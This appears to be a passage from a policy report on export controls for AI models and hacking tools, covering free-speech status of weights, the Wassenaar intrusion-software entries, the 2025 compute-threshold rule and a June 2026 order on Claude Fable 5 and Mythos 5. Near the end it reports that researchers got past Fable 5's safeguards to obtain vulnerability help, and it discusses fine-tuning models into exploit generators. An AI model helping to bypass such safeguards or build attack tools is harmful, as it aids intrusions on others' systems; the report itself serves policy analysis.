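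The opposing argument, made in Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), is that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that when a chatbot names Paul as the best Beatle and neither the user nor anyone at the company agrees, the answer is not a message from one human to another. The essay does not deny models all protection.

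The functional argument seems stronger for weights than for outputs. Snuffle's source code could teach a cryptographer Bernstein's method, but nobody can read a file of a trillion numbers that way. Researchers can extract some information from weights with special tools, so the comparison with the musical score partly holds. The courts have not resolved the matter. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that the first court to face the question for outputs was "not prepared" to call them speech at that stage, and the parties then settled.

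Even if weights are speech, courts might uphold an export control on them. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order addressed what the program did. A control entry based on a model's ability to break into computers would have a similar justification. It would also restrict less speech than a control on all large models, which should help if a court asks whether the government has gone further than necessary.

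### Licensing with First Amendment safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that governments need not wait for an answer. He thinks any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. These protections would somewhat slow the government and limit its freedom of action, but they would make the system less likely to fail if a court later ruled that weights are speech.

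The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board. The censor had to either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and in court it had to prove its case. The court had to decide promptly. Other rulings require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission simply because they dislike the speaker.

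If these rules applied to model weights, an agency might have 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish the weights unless the agency persuaded a judge to block publication. A numerical capability threshold would be a more definite standard than the current encryption regulation, under which officials decide case by case whether an export is consistent with national security and foreign policy. But the threshold would constrain officials only if the law also specified the test. If an agency could choose the scaffold and the number of attempts after seeing the model, it could often determine the result. A judge would also need to examine the test, which is awkward if its tasks must stay secret to remain useful.

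Regulation also faces legal obstacles other than free speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

### Could a government ban open weights?

People in the United States were already talking about banning Chinese AI models by July 2026, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers asked in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a state's control over the technology it depends on.

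Whether a ban can be enforced depends on what it prohibits. A government can forbid a company in its territory to release a model, and the company risks losing its offices and staff if it disobeys. The government can also order domestic websites to stop hosting a model, or forbid businesses to use it. Removing copies from private hands is far harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

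Courts have struggled to act in time even with much less popular files. Blackman, a lawyer for a company that wanted to post designs for 3D-printed guns, argued four emergency motions in five days (Blackman 2020). He won three. The fourth court issued a global injunction, but the files had already been available online by then.

A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to publish. If an American law kept a Chinese model off American servers, attackers elsewhere could still run it against American targets, while American defenders who obeyed the law could not use it to test their systems. An export control cannot solve this problem, because the model is developed outside the country imposing the control. Wassenaar could coordinate its members' rules, but China is not a member.

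The January 2025 US rule on model weights exempted published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A capability test can control the model file itself only if it comes before the first release. The United States began a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026, but according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

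## Intrusion software: a cyber control without numbers

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added tools for breaking into computers to the Dual-Use List. The tools had no measure like key length or clock speed that could be given a limit, so the members described what the tools do. Security researchers objected that the description covered their own work, and the members rewrote it in 2017. The United States did not apply the control until early 2022.

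Pressure for a control grew after it emerged, around 2010, that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, published in 2024, credits France and the United Kingdom with the 2013 proposals, and Export Law Blog traces the part on intrusion software to the British. According to Just Security, the drafters had products like FinFisher in mind. Its maker told secret police agencies that it could secretly install spyware on a target's computer through weaknesses in how software updates itself.

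### The definition

Software counts as "intrusion software" if it meets a condition about its design and another about what it does, and no exclusion applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full text in 2015:

| Element | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Design | Someone specially designed or modified the software to escape detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat protective countermeasures, on a computer or network-capable device |
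| Action | The software extracts data, changes system or user data, or alters a program's standard execution path so that it runs instructions from outside |
| Exclusions | Hypervisors, debuggers and reverse-engineering tools; digital rights management; software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover equipment |

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that make it safer to run code. For example, sandboxing stops a program from accessing the rest of the system, and address space layout randomisation shuffles the contents of memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. The standard execution path is the order in which a program normally runs its instructions. Many exploits feed a program malformed input that makes it jump to the attacker's code instead.

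Ransomware that gets past a hospital's antivirus program and encrypts patient files meets both conditions. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need any intrusion software.

Parts of the wording depend on human intentions, even though it seems technical. To decide which execution path of a program is "standard", someone has to ask what its developers meant it to do. Defenders also divert programs from that path. For example, an engineer who repairs a running program without its source code has to change its execution path, and may have to bypass the same protections as an attacker.

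### What needs a licence

Having defined intrusion software, the members left it off the list. The entries instead cover the equipment, software and knowledge behind it:

| Entry | Item | Purpose, in the current wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and their components | Generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software | The same |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology | Development of intrusion software |

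Access Now, a digital rights group, illustrated the difference with FinFisher and its Italian competitor Hacking Team. The program that hides on a victim's phone and copies messages is intrusion software, so it needs no licence, but the console a police officer uses to administer it does need one. The Stimson Center explains that the drafters wanted to control the companies that make spyware without restricting the people whose devices are infected. If the spyware itself needed a licence, a journalist could break the law by taking an infected phone abroad.

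The line is less clear for a program that does both jobs, such as one that installs itself on a victim's computer and then sends other malicious programs to nearby machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) treat such a program as intrusion software, so 4.D.4 does not cover it. Entry 4.E.1.c, however, covers unpublished knowledge of how to write intrusion software, even though the finished program can be exported freely.

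### Why the drafters described a function

No measurable property of an attack tool shows how dangerous it is. A working exploit may be only a few lines long, and its power depends on the target. An exploit that can break into millions of phones may work on very few once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw and users have installed the update, so a numerical rating would change even though the tool stayed the same.

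Drafters of control lists had faced this kind of difficulty before. At a 1975 meeting of COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the American delegation explained that the committee had resorted to the phrase "specially designed" where it was "difficult to define exactly" the equipment it wanted to embargo (minutes quoted by Judge Dyk in *United States v. Lachman*, 2004).

A functional description stays accurate as technology changes, and a manufacturer usually knows what it built its product to do. But attackers and defenders need many of the same functions. A company that tests a bank's defences has to deliver exploits to the bank's computers and control what happens next, as an attacker would.

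### The American proposal of May 2015

The United States published its version as a proposal, and BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. They would have needed one even to supply American subsidiaries or business partners in allied countries, though BIS planned to look favourably on those applications. BIS would presumptively have denied a licence for any product that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. It could also have demanded the relevant source code.

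The notice explicitly included penetration-testing products, which security teams use to attack their own networks to find weak points. It also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. The notice drew almost 300 comments. In *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security groups the objections into three categories: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research.

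Some ordinary defensive work shows what worried the researchers:

- A researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan. She can publish an exploit and a full explanation without a licence, because published information is exempt. If she explains privately to the manufacturer how the exploit works, so that it can repair the router first, she may need a licence. The rule would have made the more dangerous choice the easier one.
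- A company has security staff in Chicago and Bangalore. An unpublished analysis of how an attacker got in could need a licence before it went to India. It could also need one before an Indian colleague read it in the Chicago office, since American law treats the release of technology to a foreign national as an export.
- A bank in Frankfurt wants to buy an American penetration-testing product. The product runs whatever exploits its user loads, including new ones, so it arguably "supports" zero-day exploits and faces a presumption of denial.

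Public debate might have alerted Wassenaar's members to these problems earlier. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, criticise governments for drafting the 2013 amendment and the American proposal without extensive debate of this kind. They also point out that the clearest way to demonstrate a vulnerability is to write a proof-of-concept exploit, so a control on exploit knowledge affects the normal way of reporting flaws.

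### The 2017 exclusions

BIS decided that amending its own proposal would not solve the problem, because the problem was in the text that all Wassenaar members had agreed on. American negotiators sought changes to that text in 2016 and 2017, and the members made three in December 2017.

They replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it with "command and control", a term that security companies considered closer to malicious use. They excluded software that only provides basic updates, if it runs with the permission of the system's owner or administrator and does not install intrusion software or a controlled tool. The most important change exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident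 response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

The researcher in Texas can now explain her exploit to the Taiwanese manufacturer without a licence. She could not rely on the exclusion to share the same unpublished explanation with a friend abroad who collects exploits, because the friend is not responsible for repairing the vulnerability. The exclusion depends on who receives the explanation and for what purpose.

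### The American rule of 2021

BIS published its final version of the entries in October 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under the 2021 rule, an exporter who qualifies for ACE may ship without applying:

| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest American restrictions, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
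| Government bodies of other countries of concern, a group that includes China, Russia and Israel | No, with narrow exceptions for Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus |
| Private recipients in countries of national security concern or under an arms embargo, such as China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is an American subsidiary, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer or a medical institution |
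| Nearly everyone else | Yes |

None of this helps an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

The agency's 2022 guidance addresses some difficult cases. An American expert may train the incident responders of a private company in China under ACE, but if Chinese officials or their consultants attend and receive controlled items, the expert needs a licence. A tester who runs software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network exports nothing. The guidance also states that the regulations do not control services, so hacking for hire falls outside them unless controlled hardware, software or technical data also leaves the country.

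The settlement addressed the researchers' main complaints but lost the simplicity that makes control lists attractive. An exporter can classify a valve by measuring it, whereas for training in cyber defence BIS tells exporters to consider who is receiving it, why, what they will receive and what they will do with it.

### The European catch-all for cyber-surveillance

The EU's control list has the same Wassenaar entries, and in 2021 the EU added a catch-all clause for surveillance tools not on the list. The clause, Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, covers tools for covertly monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Exporters have much the same duties as under Article 4, except that the duty to notify depends on what their own checks reveal.

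Article 5 covers tools that 4.D.4 does not. A system that tracks phones through the mobile network enables covert surveillance, but it may not involve intrusion software because it may not defeat any protection on the phone. Article 5 also includes human rights considerations, which the Stimson Center notes are not part of decisions under Wassenaar.

National authorities can act separately, so a company refused a licence in one member state might find a more relaxed authority in another. The regulation partly addresses this. If all 27 member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the European Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations, but each state still licenses exports itself.

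An AI model trained to search intercepted messages for the names of dissidents could fall under the article, but one trained to shut down power stations would not.

### Did the entries change the trade?

There is little evidence either way. The Stimson Center cites a 2015 Stanford dissertation that used arms import data and found that Wassenaar had done little to prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional weapons. That finding has almost no bearing on spyware, since the study concerns conventional arms and most of its data predate the cyber entries.

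The American forecast of licence applications is not much better. BIS had no export figures for the new entries, so it started with $55.7 billion of telecommunications, computer and information services exports. It assumed that 12.1% of these were subject to licence requirements and that a typical shipment was worth $40,000, which gives about 168,000 shipments. It then estimated that 0.03% of them, or 50 a year, would need a licence application under the new entries, and that about 1,010 would qualify for ACE. Another 120 applications would come from older entries that the rule also changed. BIS therefore expected a narrow control, with roughly twenty exempt shipments for every licence application under the new entries, but these forecasts do not measure what happened afterwards.

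The number is small partly because many penetration-testing products encrypt their traffic or crack passwords. BIS leaves these products under the older encryption entries, so the cyber entries changed little for them.

Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, but its law automatically adopts the Wassenaar controls. The Israeli company NSO Group still sold its Pegasus spyware to many governments, with Israeli export licences, until the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2021. When a product is on a control list, the government must decide whether to license its export, and it may decide to allow the sale. But the licence requirement also made it possible for German prosecutors to charge four former FinFisher managers in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without the necessary licence.

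In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Justin Sherman (2026) judges that controls on intangible digital goods have historically fared far worse than those on physical goods. The spyware trade is consistent with that judgement, though nobody knows how large it would have become without the Wassenaar entries. Governments evidently still considered the problem unsolved in early 2024, when Switzerland proposed another surveillance entry at Wassenaar and a separate international effort on commercial hacking tools, the Pall Mall Process, began.

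### Tools or conduct

The Stimson Center recommends regulating "behaviors and outcomes" instead of technologies. Experts have never agreed on what a cyber weapon is, and many tools become weapons only through how someone uses them. A rule against attacking hospitals does not need a new definition when attackers change their software. The center suggests learning from the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which lists weapons but also requires an exporting state to assess what the buyer is likely to do with them. If the state knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or attacks on civilians, it must refuse the export.

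The center's own study contains much of the reply to this proposal. Attackers can hide their identity and governments can deny involvement, so bad conduct is hard to punish even when everyone agrees it was bad. Intent is also hard to verify beforehand. The study cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits research for protection. A programme to develop a biological weapon can look practically identical to research on defences against it. The Arms Trade Treaty also has weak enforcement, since critics complain that some parties still sell arms to likely abusers without consequences. Many countries already punish people who write or distribute malware, as Ruohonen and Kimppa note, but those laws have not ended the trade.

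A licence requirement also gives a government a chance to act before any damage occurs, and Wassenaar's members share information about sales they have approved or refused. The choice between controlling tools and controlling conduct therefore seems less stark than the debate implies. The 2017 exclusions, ACE and Article 5 all combine a description of a tool with conditions about its user. Exporters can use the description to identify which sales to check, and the conditions to distinguish a bank from a secret police force. Like any catch-all clause, this combination depends on exporters knowing their customers, which is easier for a spyware company with forty government clients than for an AI developer.

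### Is a general-purpose model "specially designed"?

A general-purpose AI model that can write exploits is not normally intrusion software, because its weights do not hide from antivirus programs or steal data. The relevant entry is 4.D.4, which covers software specially designed or modified for the "generation" of intrusion software. The model can generate intrusion software, but whether it was specially designed to do so depends on how broadly a court reads "specially designed".

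*United States v. Lachman* supports a broad reading of "specially designed". The case concerned presses that compress material evenly from all sides and can make carbon parts suitable for ballistic missiles. Presses with a chamber at least 5 inches wide needed an export licence, and so did controls specially designed for them. In 1988 an American company shipped a 4.9-inch press to India with a control panel that could also run a larger one. Three years later its engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland. The defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed exclusively for the listed machine. The court rejected this, because a manufacturer could then escape control by giving any product a second, harmless use. Theoretical compatibility was not enough for the panel to be covered, but the maker had intentionally created it for use with the larger press and it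 could in fact run one.

On that reading, a developer that deliberately trains its model to write exploits has specially designed it for that purpose, even if it also trains the model for many other tasks. The whole model would need a licence, including its unrelated abilities, such as drafting letters. But if the developer trained the model only to be good at programming, and its skill at exploits was a by-product, even the broad reading might not cover it, because nobody intended that use.

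The narrow reading relies on the definition that the United States adopted in 2013, nine years after the *Lachman* decision. This test, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrates with the garage door opener, requires properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. A general model has few of these, because it writes exploits largely with its ordinary programming skills. *Specially Designed FAQs* (BIS, 2014) also describes a release for general-purpose software developed without a particular item or type of item in mind. The maker must prove this with documents from the development period, which would give AI developers a reason not to record any ambition to build a hacking tool.

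For an ordinary general model, the narrow reading seems stronger under current American law, though a developer with a large training programme devoted to exploits could not be confident of it. But someone who further trains a general model specifically to produce intrusion software has "modified" it for that purpose, so 4.D.4 applies on either reading. The entry could also cover a scaffold built to deliver a model's exploits to their targets, even if the model itself needed no licence.

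If a developer keeps the model on its own servers in the United States, a foreign customer's use of it would not count as an export of the model if BIS applied its guidance on penetration testing. The exploit that the customer receives is not controlled either. An unpublished explanation of how to write the exploit might be controlled technology under 4.E.1.c, so the developer could need a licence to send the customer the explanation but not the exploit.

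Under either reading, whether a model is controlled doesn't depend on how good it is. A hobbyist would need a licence to privately sell a small model trained only on exploits to a customer outside the exceptions, even if the model could barely write an exploit that works. A general model that could break into the systems of most of that customer's competitors might not need one.

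## The 2025 US rule on model weights: control by training compute

The intrusion software entries describe what a tool does and set no numerical threshold. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set one for AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the American control list as entry 4E091. The entry's only technical parameter was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, but its notes cover problems that will arise with any compute threshold.

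### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry applied to the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A parameter here means any value the model learns in training. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data.

Exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country. An exception waived this for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Those companies could keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, if they stored them securely. BIS planned to presume denial of licences for all other companies. An American developer could have sent its weights to a German company's data centre in Brazil without a licence,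 but BIS would probably have refused a licence to send them to a Polish company in Warsaw. The entry also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. The Polish company could still have paid for access to the same model on the developer's servers. BIS wanted to keep the weights from people who might misuse them, because someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The entry did not cover a customer who persuaded the hosted model to write an exploit.

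### Counting the operations

A technical note to the entry derives the usual formula from a single layer of a neural network with *N* weights. Passing one item of data through the layer takes *N* multiplications and *N* additions, or 2*N* operations. Working backwards, to calculate how each weight should change, takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* items therefore takes about

*C* = 6*ND*

operations. For a language model, *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes.

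Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on another 700 billion tokens, the total rises to 1.002 × 10^26 and the weights need a licence.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, published by a Chinese developer in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the parameters in use are counted and 6.0 × 10^25 if all are. The note's example is a layer that uses every weight, but under the note exporters count the operations that training requires, which suggests the lower figure. The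 largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 15.6 trillion tokens. Both models were below the threshold, and the entry would not have covered them anyway because they were open-weight.

### Published models and what people build on them

The entry excluded all published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks "for now". Small companies and independent researchers could use them, including for work on defences against cyberattacks.

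A second exclusion was meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one. Requiring licences for them would only burden their American developers, since a hostile buyer could download the better model. Officials would estimate how many operations it takes, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one, and closed models trained with fewer operations would need no licence. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 would in effect have raised the limit from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. To give exporters certainty, the note adds that the estimate should not fall when algorithms improve.

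BIS described this exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, but the note compares the number of training operations. BIS also wrote that developers of closed models had private methods that got more capability out of the same computation. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and better methods could therefore be more capable than the best open-weight model and still fall under the exclusion in this example.

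The exclusion also brought capability testing back into a rule that seemed to avoid it. To find the most capable published model, officials would use "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but the note does not name the benchmarks. General benchmarks can hide large differences in cyber capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes open-weight models as comparable in performance to proprietary ones, but also reports a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In 41 tasks on a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. An exclusion based on general ability could therefore exempt closed models that are much better at attacking computers than any model already published.

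The rule also exempted developers who trained a published model further, as long as they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the estimate for the best published model, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) The 25% limit is higher only when the estimate exceeds 10^26 operations. For example, if the estimate were 3 × 10^26, a developer could add 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

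This allowance leaves ample room to build a hacking model. Fine-tuning a published 400-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of exploits and attack records would take 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the lower limit. The result could be far more dangerous than the original, and its owner could sell it privately without falling under 4E091, although the older entry for software that generates intrusion software might still apply.

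### Why BIS adopted the rule, and why it dropped it

BIS gave two reasons for controlling weights so strictly. A thief can instantly copy them to anywhere in the world, and a terrorist group that obtained them might keep a model's full abilities permanently, so even one diversion could be disastrous.

BIS chose compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that links performance to model size, the amount of data and compute. It promised to consider better measures as they became available. As with the computer thresholds, it based the lower bound on what was already available abroad. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were stored around the world and foreign developers offered their own, so BIS thought it was too late to control them. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

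Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations. These objections apply to the whole rule, most of which concerned chips, and don't address whether compute is a good measure of a model.

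A year after the announcement, GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that BIS had only stopped enforcing it. GAO also concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the old rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. BIS repealed the old rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. There is no licensing record from which to judge how the entry would have worked.

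### The case for compute

BIS points out that developers of advanced models set a compute budget at the outset, so a company knows roughly how much compute it will use and can plan for a licence months before it has a model to export. A capability score comes much later, after the company has paid for training, and may be unexpected.

An auditor can also check the figure in two independent ways. The first is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The second is to estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. A company that reported half as many operations would have to account for the other 48 days. The auditor would need to know how many bits the chips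 used for each number, since chips process shorter numbers faster and the entry counts all operations equally.

Compute is also harder to understate by accident than a capability score. Careless bookkeeping might understate a training run's compute by some percentage, but not by a factor of ten. Deliberate avoidance is easier, because a developer can stop 1% short of the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, with almost no difference to the model.

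### What compute leaves out

BIS claimed only that compute correlates with performance "given a fixed model architecture", but architectures and training methods change. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued, a developer in December 2026 could use about 1.4 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in January 2025. The estimate is rough, and its range of 5 to 14 months per halving puts the December 2026 figure anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. It is also based on how well models predict text, not how well they hack.

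Better methods probably also help the largest training runs, so the most compute still tends to produce the strongest models. This makes compute a fair way to find the frontier, but a worse way to mark a fixed level of danger. As training runs grow, more ordinary products cross the threshold, which puts pressure on regulators to raise it. But a regulator concerned with a particular capability has to lower the threshold as methods improve, and the entry provided only for increases.

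A further difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model picks up much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1 model, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

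4E091 included a provision for this. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it too. Suppose a company spent 10^24 operations training a small model, mostly on private outputs from a model with unpublished weights that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model would have counted as at least 1.21 × 10^26 operations and needed a licence, even though its own training used only 1% of the threshold.

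That provision would be hard to apply outside the company that owns both models. A competitor that collects a closed model's answers through a paid account usually cannot find out how much compute went into the model. The provision also has no effect if the outputs are public, and little effect if the larger model's weights are public. R1's weights were public, so DeepSeek would have had to add only the modest amount of compute used to generate the examples.

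The entry also did not count computation at run time. A model can do better with the same weights if it reasons for longer or tries a task more often. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. By the note's arithmetic, generating a token takes about 2*N* operations. A buyer of the trillion-parameter model could generate a million tokens with 2 × 10^18 operations, a fifty-millionth of the threshold, so extra effort on a single target takes little computation compared with training.

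The most serious objection for cyber control is that training compute does not distinguish between kinds of ability. A closed model trained with 10^26 operations to forecast the weather would need a licence, while a small one built to break into hospital networks would not. Governments can set different compute thresholds for different kinds of training data. A 2023 American executive order required reports on general models above 10^26 operations but set the line at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This approach would be awkward for hacking because the relevant data is largely ordinary computer code, which nearly every general model trains on.

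### The EU's lower line

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but developers above it need no licence to export their weights. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users.

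A presumption suits a rough measure better than a fixed limit does, because it leaves room to correct errors in both directions. But it gives exporters less of the certainty they want from a control list. China's draft control list of October 2026 returned to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The four tests applied to training compute

Training compute depends on how a model was made, so on the first test it stays fixed after the sale unless the buyer trains the model further, and the entry counted further training. But an inspector with a copy of the weights can count only the parameters and cannot work out the training compute, because the file does not show how many tokens the developer used. Enforcing a compute threshold therefore requires the developer's records or an investigation of its data centres.

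Under the second test, a company that trains its own model from scratch can work out the answer long before export, but one that uses another company's outputs may not be able to. Anyone relying on the exclusion for models behind the published frontier would need to get an estimate from the government or ask BIS to classify the model.

Two laboratories with the same training records should get nearly the same count, and agree much more closely than they could expect to on a capability test. Small differences in method still matter near the limit. The formula omits some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text, and including it could push the 9.6 × 10^25 example over the limit.

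Compute does worst on the fourth test. At a given time, training compute correlates with general ability, and more generally able models are often better at attacking computers. A high threshold would therefore catch many of the models that worry governments, but it would also restrict everything else those models can do and miss a small model trained specifically to attack computers.

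## The June 2026 US order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time, and it set no threshold. Entry 4E091 was still law, but BIS had stopped enforcing it, and it would not have covered people who use a model over the internet. The Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, instead relied on a catch-all clause and sent an is-informed letter to one company, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic shut down its two strongest products for customers everywhere.

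### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with an attack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

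Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It now needed an "individually-validated license" (quoted in News Times, 2026) before it gave either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

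In the letter, the government threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained help with software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A billing address in Texas does not show whether the engineer using the account is a German citizen. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

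The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

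By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for government tests.

### The legal grounds

The letter cited two provisions, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

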